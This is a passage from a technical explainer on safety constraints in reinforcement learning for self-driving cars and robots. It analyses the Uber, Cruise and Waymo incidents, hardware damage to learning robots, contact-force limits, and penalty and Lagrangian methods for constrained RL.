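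Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. They say that avoiding such positions altogether would mean "staying in the parking lot". They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they base its rules on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions but not to guard against everything. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. With human drivers on the road, the guarantee covers only the car's own responsibility for accidents.

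The safe gap is guaranteed to prevent a collision only if its assumptions hold. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a rear car that started 29.35 m behind and brakes only as hard as it must will hit it. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk but increase the safe gap to 54 m, the same as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what one driver may expect of another.

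Under RSS, a car can also hit a pedestrian without being responsible. If someone is waiting at a red pedestrian light, an approaching car with a green light may keep its normal speed, and it breaks no rule if the person steps out when it is too close to stop. A car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not dash out faster than some reasonable speed.

RSS applies however the car chooses its actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of driving commands as a reinforcement learning problem, with the safety rules as separate constraints on those commands. Applying the rules still requires knowing where other road users are, and several of the best-documented crashes of automated cars began with a mistake about that. None of the published findings on the cases below attributes them to reinforcement learning.

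### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

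The car was travelling at about 44 mph, close to the 20 m/s of the worked example, when its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was about 107 m away. With the delay and braking of that example, a car at this speed can stop if it reacts by 35 m, a little under two seconds before it would reach her. The system therefore had more than three seconds in which a stop was still possible. It spent them changing its mind:

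| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
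| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, which together would have shown it moving steadily across the road. The system's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told investigators that the delay was meant to prevent needless violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian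 at 39 mph, having lost some speed earlier because it was approaching a planned turn.

The software's braking limits also nearly doubled the car's stopping distance. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 20 m/s, a stop within those limits takes about 42 m, even with no delay before braking starts. Police estimated that the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stop in about 22 m.

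A car can avoid hitting someone who is moving by slowing down, even if it doesn't stop. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated its braking system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

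The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up only about one second before the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Engineers, rather than a learned policy, chose the one-second wait and the ban on braking to soften a crash. But a policy trained to avoid needless hard braking could learn similar behaviour if false alarms were common in its training and pedestrians in the road were rare.

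### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) gave the distance as about 20 feet (6 m) in a report filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

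*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is the most detailed public analysis of the Cruise crash. It draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The pedestrian had first walked across the taxi's own lane. During the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted, correctly, that she would leave the lane before the taxi arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users, and the taxi continued to accelerate.

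The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). With the half-second delay of the worked example, it would have needed 8.3 m to stop, so the collision would already have been inevitable. Exponent used the taxi's actual braking delay and found that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided her completely. The software sent its braking command about half a second later. By then it had largely lost track of her as a pedestrian and was reacting to an unidentified object in the road.

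The Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after one. Engineers call the aim of pulling over a *minimal risk condition*, which in practice means a stable stop away from traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car drove on because its software had the wrong locations for the woman, the point of contact on the car, and the car itself.

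The Cruise robotaxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian. It stopped because the software treated a slipping wheel as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging.

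Machine learning had a documented role in predicting her path. The car pulled over as a programmed response to a wrong diagnosis.

### A child in Santa Monica, January 2026

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the same month. Press accounts give few details. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news article, reports that the child came out from behind a parked car, that the taxi slowed sharply before the impact, and that the injuries were minor.

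On that description, the crash resembles the hidden-child case in RSS, and the taxi's speed before the child appeared is what matters. Suppose a child steps out 6 m ahead of a car with a 0.5-second delay and braking of 8 m/s². At 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), the car stops just in time. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it covers 5 m before the brakes act and is still moving at 9.2 m/s when it hits the child. These figures are invented and do not describe the Santa Monica crash. A car near a school may therefore have to slow down for children it cannot see, since reacting faster once one appears can only partly make up for a higher speed.

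It is up to investigators to determine whether Waymo's car drove at a suitable speed. These accounts don't show what part, if any, a learned component played.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, apparently without hitting anyone. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke this rule. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's school district reported six more cases between May and November, none with injuries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school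 buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Waymo's cars usually detected school buses and slowed or stopped, but then set off again too early. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was waiting, the software could determine that it was in the bus's way and move it to clear the path. The requirement not to obstruct the bus had outweighed the requirement to remain stopped. One penalty can outweigh another in the same way in a reward function that adds them up, although Waymo does not say in the recall documents that this behaviour was learned.

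Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had counted 20 citations by 1 December. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

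The fix may have had some effect despite the regulator's statement. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, so the period before the fix lasted about three months and the period after it almost a year. Comparing the two periods would require the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. Atlanta's cases, however, go back to May, before that software was released, so the fault named in the recall may not explain all of them.

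At least one later case had a different immediate cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Waymo argued in its recall documents that the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses. If so, a child in the road would still have had some protection. The company also cites a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. By that standard, the violations, which hurt nobody, are traffic offences with a small effect on overall safety.

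But the stopping rule exists because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see. A car that passes anyway depends entirely on reacting in time, and its stopping distance limits what any reaction can do. The three-line grid at 240 MW was similarly one failure away from a blackout.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. The two districts had counted 26 passes by December 2025, and even if each had carried a 10% chance of hitting a child, there would still be a 6% chance of no collisions. The true risk was probably far lower, but 26 passes are too few to show that. The violations are frequent enough to count, and they revealed the fault before anyone was injured, which is reason enough to treat them as serious. However, a count does not distinguish a slow pass beside an empty pavement from one with a student in the road.

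### What a driving policy needs

A constraint on contact comes too late. The policy has to check whether its next action leaves enough room to stop:

$$v'\rho + \frac{(v')^2}{2b} \le d'$$

Here $v'$ is the speed after the action and $d'$ is the length of road ahead that will then be clear. Suppose the car from the worked example has 36 m of clear road at 20 m/s. It satisfies the condition now, but if it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, it will have 34 m and need 35 m, so it has to start slowing down now. If a parked van blocks the car's view, $d'$ must be measured only to the point where an unseen pedestrian could enter the road. Similarly, $b$ must be the braking the software will actually command, which in Tempe was much less than the car could do.

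The condition is only as good as the estimate of $d'$. In Tempe, the system acted on whichever classification it currently preferred, and most of these put the pedestrian safely outside the car's lane. A more cautious policy would consider every explanation of the sensor data that is still plausible. If $H$ is the set of those explanations, the constraint becomes

$$\max_{h \in H} \, c(s_h, a, s'_h) \le \bar{c}$$

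where $s_h$ and $s'_h$ are the present and next states if explanation $h$ is true. This has the same form as the N-1 criterion, with possible mistakes of perception in place of possible line failures. An object that might be a person walking across the road would then be enough to make the car slow down, even if "parked vehicle" seemed more likely. A pedestrian who vanished from the tracker after a collision a few feet away would stay in $H$ until something ruled her out.

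If $H$ includes every remote possibility, false alarms will make the car brake for plastic bags, and it may never get through a crowd. This problem led Althoff and colleagues to accept some probability of collision. Uber's experience suggests that a car can sometimes react sooner without many more false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed the brakes to act faster and kept an object's history when its classification changed. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. In a simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

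Finally, the car needs a safe action for when something has already gone wrong. Cruise had one, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car. A backup controller, the simple trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy has no safe action, should have to confirm the conditions that make its own action safe before it moves the car. After a possible collision with a person, it should usually keep the car still until a human has checked. However, a stopped car can block a fire engine, and the Austin case shows that a human's instruction can also lead to a violation.

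A policy cannot learn what to do after a collision if its training episodes end at the first contact. Many simulations end there because they treat a crash as a final state with a large penalty. A policy trained this way would have no training for situations like the one in which the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian.

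## How can one action damage a robot or hurt someone near it?

A robot has to make contact with things to walk, grasp or kick, so its policy cannot treat all contact as a failure the way a driving policy can treat any collision. Safety limits for robots therefore apply to quantities such as force, torque, speed and temperature. Crossing a limit may break a gear immediately or only shorten its life slightly.

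Many learned policies for robots choose a target angle for each joint, and a motor controller converts the gap between the target and the actual angle into torque, or turning force. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots to play soccer this way. In their model of the motors, torque grows by 21.1 newton-metres (Nm) for each radian of gap, up to a maximum of 4.1 Nm. A joint at rest therefore receives full torque whenever its target is more than about 11° away, and a single exploratory action can easily set such a target.

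### The force of a collision

Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s hits a steel table. Its *effective mass*, the mass that the table has to stop, is 5 kg. This is less than the mass of the whole arm because some of the joints give way. If the arm and the table together yield by 2 mm, the average force is

$$F = \frac{mv^2}{2d} = \frac{5 \times 1^2}{2 \times 0.002} = 1250 \text{ N}$$

This is roughly the weight of a 127 kg object. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is twice the average.

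| Speed | Stopping distance | Average force | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 mm | 313 N | 8 ms |
| 1 m/s | 2 mm | 1,250 N | 4 ms |
| 2 m/s | 2 mm | 5,000 N | 2 ms |
| 1 m/s | 20 mm | 125 N | 40 ms |
| 2 m/s | 20 mm | 500 N | 20 ms |

Doubling the speed quadruples the force, and padding that makes the stopping distance ten times longer cuts the force to a tenth. The formula leaves out the force from the motors, which may keep pushing after the arm has stopped.

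The last column matters for control because the soccer policy chooses an action every 25 ms, so a 4 ms impact can begin and end between two of its decisions. Even a motor controller that updates every 5 ms may miss it. A force sensor in the wrist can stop the arm from pushing further, but it cannot undo the first peak in force when the arm hits a hard surface.

Limits on position and speed have to prevent damage before it occurs. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of practical experience, describes grasping robots that reject any action outside the space above a bin and can also limit the arm's speed. This protects the arm from objects in its geometric model, but the robots rely on a force sensor for everything else.

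### Torque and broken gears

A gearbox has a rated torque that it can carry continuously and a higher torque at which its teeth break. Kushwaha and colleagues write that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage, but they don't describe a case of this. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean the rated torque or the breaking torque. According to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), joint motors can often withstand brief peaks of three to five times their rated torque. Slightly exceeding the rating for one step is therefore a violation but usually harmless, while a step at ten times the rating may destroy the joint.

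Haarnoja and colleagues trained policies for the soccer robots, which are 51 cm tall and weigh 3.5 kg, entirely in simulation before running them on the real machines. Energetic steps and kicks often overloaded the knees and broke their gears, so the researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 Nm at the knee. In their model, the motor itself could produce only 4.1 Nm. The damaging load came from the foot striking the ground or the ball, so a cap on motor torque alone would not have removed it.

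With this penalty and a reward for staying upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears". This evidence is anecdotal because Haarnoja and colleagues report no count of breakages before or after. They had also changed the hardware, adding bumpers to the torso, fitting new forearms that no longer snagged on cables, and modifying the hips to spread the load more evenly. The hips still worked loose and needed regular maintenance.

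### Heat that a policy cannot observe

Two humanoid robots broke while Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) were collecting data for *ASAP*. The researchers had trained policies in simulation to copy athletic movements, such as jumps and kicks, and ran them on real Unitree G1 humanoids to measure how the robots differed from the simulation. The movements rapidly overheated the joint motors and led to hardware failures. Correcting the simulation for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements. The researchers settled for 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints.

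The training reward penalized exceeding torque limits but had no term for temperature, and the policy did not observe temperature either. Heat builds up over many steps. A motor's heat output grows roughly with the square of its torque, so a jump at twice the torque produces about four times the heat. A jump that is safe with cold motors can ruin them once several earlier jumps have heated them, and a policy that observes only joint positions and movements cannot distinguish the two situations.

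In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot for reinforcement learning research whose observations can include motor temperature. They offer a version for about $500 instead of $2,200, but warn that its plastic-geared motors are more prone to wear and overheating.

### Jerky commands and slow wear

Many algorithms explore by adding random noise to each action. If the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the last, the target angle jumps back and forth, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the resulting jerks can damage gearboxes and motors. Haarnoja and colleagues passed every command through a filter:

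$$u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + 0.2\,a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's choice and $u_t$ is the command that the motor controller receives. If the policy's choice flips between two values at every step, the filter reduces the swing to a ninth of its original size. A lasting change takes five steps, or 125 ms, to reach 67% of its full size, so the filter also delays any sudden movement that the robot needs to keep its balance.

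Wear can make a policy fail even when nothing breaks. In one grasping system in the same review, worn fingers lowered performance by 5% within 800 grasps on a single robot. The review also reports that learned walking policies can stop working after a few weeks because the robot has changed. A policy that passed its safety tests on a new robot may therefore violate its constraints as the robot wears.

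In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation and noticed parts of OpenAI's robot hand breaking over time. A larger wrist pulley reduced the stress on one tendon and made it last more than three times longer than average. New tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer. The team also set each motor's torque limit by hand, to the lowest value that still let the hand reach its commanded positions, and found that this avoided breakage better than their automated methods. They do not report how many parts broke.

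### Falls

A fall can jolt a robot, overload its joints and damage exposed sensors. The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy, but the cross-sections of its parts are only four times as large.

The *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) project recorded 38 falls of its lightweight robot on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. The falls led to two hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and the researchers usually had the robot running again within 3 to 5 seconds. Meng and colleagues write that one uncontrolled fall can damage the sensors and motors of a full-scale humanoid (30 to 80 kg) beyond repair, but they report no incident or repair count to support this.

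Their own method starts when a fall is already unavoidable. A small neural network detects this about 0.4 seconds before impact on average, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, takes over to limit the damage. They compared it with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls of a G1:

| Response | Mean peak contact force | Highest torque relative to rating | Contact with protected parts, such as head or hands |
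|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the walking policy | 4,036 N | 12.5 times | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 6.4 times | 82% |
| Let the joints move against damping | 3,138 N | 5.7 times | 56% |
| Use the trained fall policy | 1,279 N | 2.5 times | 0.7% |

Only the trained policy kept the torque ratio below the three to five times that motors can often withstand. On a real G1, the policy's peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22% lower than with damping. The table shows a much larger reduction, a 68% cut in contact force between the first and last rows, but it uses a different measure and baseline. The real test therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't confirm its size in the table. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

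A controller's actions still matter after a fall becomes unavoidable, just as braking still matters before an unavoidable car crash. An ordinary policy may respond badly because it wasn't trained for falling. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy without special training produced higher contact forces than a controller that held a default pose.

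Cutting the power is not a safe default either. The same study found that a robot with no motor torque did worst on all three damage measures. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) likewise reports the highest accelerations and joint forces for a robot that went limp. An emergency stop that suits an arm bolted to a table can make a standing humanoid collapse.

### Failures that a reset undoes

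The Berkeley falls were recoverable, but a person had to help. Recovery depends on the whole set-up, including who is nearby and which spare parts they have. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, had an arm practise moving a cube into a tray and back. When the cube ended up out of reach, the arm could do nothing more, but a person could put the cube back. The *RBO Hand 3* (2022), a soft robot hand with inflatable parts, has had failures that its developers can repair within ten minutes. A stripped gear may end the experiment if the laboratory has no spare.

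Even minor falls add up when a robot learns by trial and error. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated robot fell about 9,600 times during training, despite having a recovery controller with a 97% catch rate. At the Berkeley robot's rate of one hardware failure per 19 falls, that would mean about 500 repairs, though the comparison is crude because the robots differ. In the same study, recovery controllers below a certain quality led to about three times as many falls as PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

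Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, allow collisions while a one-tenth-scale car learns to drive fast on real indoor tracks. The car's speed is limited to 3 m/s, and the track walls are duct hoses. After each collision, a fixed controller frees the car at no more than 1 m/s, then returns control to the learning policy. People only put the car on the track and change its batteries.

The reward pays for speed and includes a penalty for each collision. Standard algorithms add a hidden second penalty, because they end the episode at the collision and count all later reward as lost. ReBound counts only the delay. If recovery takes $\tau$ steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of later reward that a collision costs is

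$$1 - \gamma^{\tau}$$

Recovery in simulation takes 38 steps on average, or about two seconds, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision reduces later reward by 32% instead of 100%.

On the first real track, the car averaged 2.0 m/s with ReBound and 1.4 m/s with the standard rule, based on one training run each. In simulation, with five runs per method, ReBound's final policies still crashed in about a third of test episodes on the two longer circuits, compared with 73% and 87% for the standard rule. Another version treated recovery as if it took almost no time, which gave the car too little reason to avoid collisions, and it crashed in every test episode.

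The formula also shows why the method does not extend to irreversible failures. For a wrecked car, $\tau$ is infinite and a collision removes all later reward, as under the standard rule. But a recovery of 640 steps, or 32 seconds, already removes 99.8% of it, so the formula gives almost the same result for a half-minute pause as for a destroyed machine. Learned estimates can also dangerously understate the loss. Small networks trained with 640-step recoveries still assigned collisions 31% of the later reward, instead of the 0.2% that the formula gives.

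Honda and colleagues assume that collisions are recoverable and leave irrecoverable ones to future work. This assumption is reasonable on their track, where the car is small and slow and cannot leave the course. If the car weighs 4 kg, it has 18 joules of kinetic energy at 3 m/s, whereas a 1,500 kg car at 20 m/s has 300,000 joules. Violations during training are acceptable when recovery is reliable, nobody can be hit, and the owner can afford the total damage from the collisions.

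### Injury to people

None of the breakages above injured anyone. A robot's owner may choose to accept the cost of damage to it, but a bystander has not chosen to risk injury. A policy can also protect the robot without protecting people. For example, the fall policy of Meng and colleagues receives large penalties for impacts to the robot's head or hands, but its reward has no term for what the robot lands on.

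For robots that share space with people, engineers limit the force and pressure of contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets limits for different regions of the body. It distinguishes a brief blow, after which the person can move away, from clamping, where the robot traps part of the body against something.

For a brief blow, a simple model treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. The highest speed that keeps the peak force below $F_{\max}$ is

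$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $m_r$ is the robot's effective mass and $m_h$ is the mass of the body part. Take an invented limit of 150 N and the same 5 kg arm. If it hits a chest with a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, it may move at no more than 0.45 m/s. At 1 m/s, the peak force would be 333 N. This is far less than against the steel table, but only because the chest itself yields by 13 mm. Padding as soft as the chest would raise the permitted speed to 0.64 m/s.

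A hand lying flat on a table cannot move away, so the robot's full 5 kg contributes to the impact. With a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, the permitted speed falls to 0.24 m/s. Limiting speed doesn't prevent clamping injuries, because the motors keep pushing after contact. A joint that exerts 100 Nm through an arm half a metre long presses with 200 N at any speed. The robot therefore needs a torque limit as well. A stop that locks its joints could leave the hand trapped.

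These limits cover only blunt contact, and a knife held by the robot can cause serious injury at much lower forces. They are also of little use for falling humanoids. Even with the trained fall policy, the simulated peak contact force averaged 1,279 N, more than eight times the limit in the example, so the practical protection is to keep people out of reach.

### Limits for a learning robot

The motor controller needs to enforce torque and temperature limits, whatever the policy commands. The soccer policy often missed its 25 ms deadline for producing an action, and a landing foot can load and unload the knee within that time. Projecting the policy's commands onto torque limits can help, but this acts only when there is a new command. The policy still needs its own limits on speed and landing force, because the broken knee gears show that an impact can put more load on a joint than its motor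 can.

The constraints must also hold from the first command on the real machine. Lupu and colleagues' robot learns to walk from scratch in about an hour of real movement, so its hardware must withstand every early mistake. With policies trained in simulation, the risk comes later, when they run on real hardware. The soccer robots and the G1 humanoids broke while running policies that had already finished a round of training. In both cases, a penalty on excess torque was one term in a weighted sum. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that constrained reinforcement learning might give better results.

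Wear needs a running total. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list limits on joint speed and acceleration as constraints, but list wear among the goals that operators trade off against performance. Telrandhe and Sharma log the total angle through which all joints turn during each attempt. This is easy to measure, but a gentle movement counts as much as a violent one over the same distance. Their policies also learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Engineers often estimate fatigue with Miner's rule, which takes the load into account:

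$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times a part has carried load $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times it could carry that load before failing. The part is likely to fail when $D$ reaches 1. Suppose a knee gear can survive a million ordinary steps or 2,000 hard landings. After 100,000 steps and 1,000 hard landings, $D$ is $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. A shock that breaks the gear immediately has $N_i = 1$, so it adds 1 to $D$.

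A robot needs a hard constraint against any single destructive shock and a limit on the total damage from smaller ones. This limit resembles an expected-cost constraint, but it applies to the actual damage one machine accumulates across episodes. A simulator that starts every episode with an undamaged robot doesn't track this accumulated damage.

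## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning permit violations?

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm weighs violations against reward, and it has to try actions to learn which ones cause violations. After Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty for torque peaks, for example, their soccer robots still broke knee gears, though rarely. Most algorithms designed for constraints limit only the average level of violation, so individual violations can still occur.

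### Trying actions of unknown danger

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. The arm may flail at random at the start of training and hit anyone within reach. A penalty for hitting people can't prevent the first collision, because the algorithm receives it only after the arm has hit someone.

The danger shrinks as the policy improves but does not disappear. Many robot policies add random noise from a bell curve to their actions, so every action has some probability. If a dangerous command lies four standard deviations from the average, the noise reaches it about once in 31,600 steps, or once every 13 minutes at 40 actions a second. Engineers can switch the noise off after training, but a robot that is still learning needs it.

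Violations during training matter little in a simulator. But in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expect more training to move to the real world, because people and very complex systems will be too hard to simulate well.

### Penalties as prices

Suppose a risky action earns 1 more than the safe alternative and fails once in 10,000 times. If each failure costs a penalty $P$, the average gain from taking the risk is

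$$1 - \frac{P}{10{,}000}$$

Suppose a risky action adds 1 unit of reward each time it is taken but causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts. Its expected net reward is positive whenever the penalty for failure is below 10,000. An algorithm that maximises average reward will then learn to take the risk every time, and over a million attempts it will cause about 100 failures. The algorithm is working correctly, because the designer gave failure a finite penalty that the gains can outweigh. Even with a penalty of a million, taking the risk still increases average reward if the action fails less than once in a million attempts.

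Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the prices in published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared three outcomes: the car arrives, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. If a share $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

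where $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. Take an invented reward of 1 per kilometre, a crash penalty of 100 and a 10 km trip. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10, and crashing halfway earns $5 - 100 = -95$. The two sides are equal at $p = 95/105$, or about 90%. This works out at one crash every 100 km, since 100 km of progress pays for one crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at a million.

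Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine reward functions. Seven of them gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

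Designers have reason to keep penalties low, because a heavy penalty will teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that the usable range can be narrow. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot committed a massive number of violations. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

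Ray and colleagues point out that designers cannot tell before training which weight will produce the safety they want. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The choice of what to penalize matters as well as the size of the penalty. If the reward function penalizes only collisions, a near miss scores the same as a wide, careful pass. Some designers therefore penalize a short time to collision, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), or make the penalty grow with the speed of impact.

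### The Lagrangian method

OpenAI recommends choosing the outcome instead of the price. The designer of a self-driving taxi would set an acceptable collision rate, and the training process would raise the fine for collisions until the taxi met it. This is the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the average total reward of an episode, $J_C$ is the average total cost, and $d$ is the permitted cost, or budget. The most common way to solve it combines the two quantities in a single formula, the *Lagrangian*:

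$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". The algorithm first improves the policy at the current price. It then measures the average cost and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

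$\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The table shows this rule applied to a made-up series of costs, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting weight of zero.

| Round | Average cost | Price if the budget is 10 | Price if the budget is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
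| 7 | 14 | 2.4 | 9.4 |

With a violation limit of 10, the penalty for violations rises for three rounds because the policy is over the limit. The policy becomes more careful, its violations fall below 10, and the penalty drops. By round 6 the penalty is small again, and in round 7 the policy is back over the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that such swings are inherent in the method. The penalty weight is a running total of past excesses over the safety limit, so it lags behind the policy's current behaviour. Proofs that the method eventually meets the limit assume that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many policies that exceed the limit along the way. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the weight, one for the present excess and one for how fast it is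 changing, which damped the swings in their tests.

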